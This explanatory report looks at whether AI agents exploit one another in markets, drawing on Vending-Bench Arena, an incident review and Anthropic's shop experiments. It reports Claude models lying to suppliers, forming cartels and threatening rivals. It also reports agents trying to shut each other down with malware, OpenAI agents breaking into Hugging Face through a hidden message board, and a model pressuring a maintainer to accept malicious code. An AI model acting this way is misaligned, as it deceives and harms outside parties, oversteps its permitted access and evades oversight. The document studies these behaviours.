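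Bichler and colleagues also put the two kinds of language-model agent in the same market. The first sometimes held a high price while the second reacted to its own sales and learned to undercut it. These agents differed in set-up but not in developer, which suggests that an agent could exploit a copy of the same model whose operator had deployed it differently.

### Claude as the aggressor

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending business for a long period. In its Arena version, several models run competing businesses. These tests don't support the view that Claude is the honest model that others exploit.

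Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. Andon Labs had seen similar behaviour from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but little from Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 was also the most cooperative of the 25 models in Affonso's games, so a model that gives up points to sustain cooperation in an abstract game may still lie when it runs a business.

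Training seems to explain part of this. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes Claude lying, forming illegal cartels, threatening rivals and refusing refunds in the Arena. According to the review, Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Opus 4.8. Because both were removed together, it is unclear which was responsible, but the training against hostile agents would fit what happened to the trained bargaining agents, which became less honest as they became harder to beat.

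Agents from the same developer can also be hostile to one another. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents had to convert the same body of code into different programming languages. Because their instructions conflicted, they tried to shut one another down and sometimes resorted to self-replicating malware.

### Cases outside simulations

Anderson reviews three serious incidents, and all of them involved groups of agents.

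In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They set up a hidden message board using file names, shared ways of breaking in, and justified continuing partly by pointing out that their peers were doing the same. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to others. OpenAI had switched off some monitoring for the evaluation, and outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote.

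In the second, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Copies of the model also coordinated through public code repositories, although the runs were meant to be separate. In the third, the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and assign them to other Claude agents.

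None of the three cases shows one developer's agent exploiting the cooperativeness of another's. In each case, the agents that worked together came from the same developer, and the victims were companies or people. In the OpenAI case, agents were too ready to follow their peers, but those peers did not gain at their expense. In the spying campaign, a human group misled the Claude agents about the purpose of their work while trying to get around their safeguards.

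In the nearest real case, a cooperative agent lost money to human customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by a modified version of Claude. Employees goaded it into selling products, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The shop would have been better off refusing those sales, so the customers exploited it even by the strict safe-payoff standard. Eagerness to please probably contributed, although a poor grasp of prices could have caused the same losses.

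In Project Deal, Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, agents traded real goods with each other, but all the agents were Claude models. Claude first interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell, their asking prices and their negotiating style, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then traded in four parallel markets, two with only Opus agents and two that mixed Opus and Haiku, so the company could compare what the same item sold for with a stronger and a weaker agent.

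The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that exploitation between developers' agents doesn't happen. These agents have only recently begun to deal with one another, and the incidents that became public were break-ins, which give victims a reason to investigate. A customer whose agent pays $20 too much may never find out, as Haiku's users in Project Deal didn't. When two companies' agents make a deal, each company normally sees only its own agent's instructions and reasoning, so neither can tell whether the other agent lied about its own limit or knew the limit of the agent it was dealing with.
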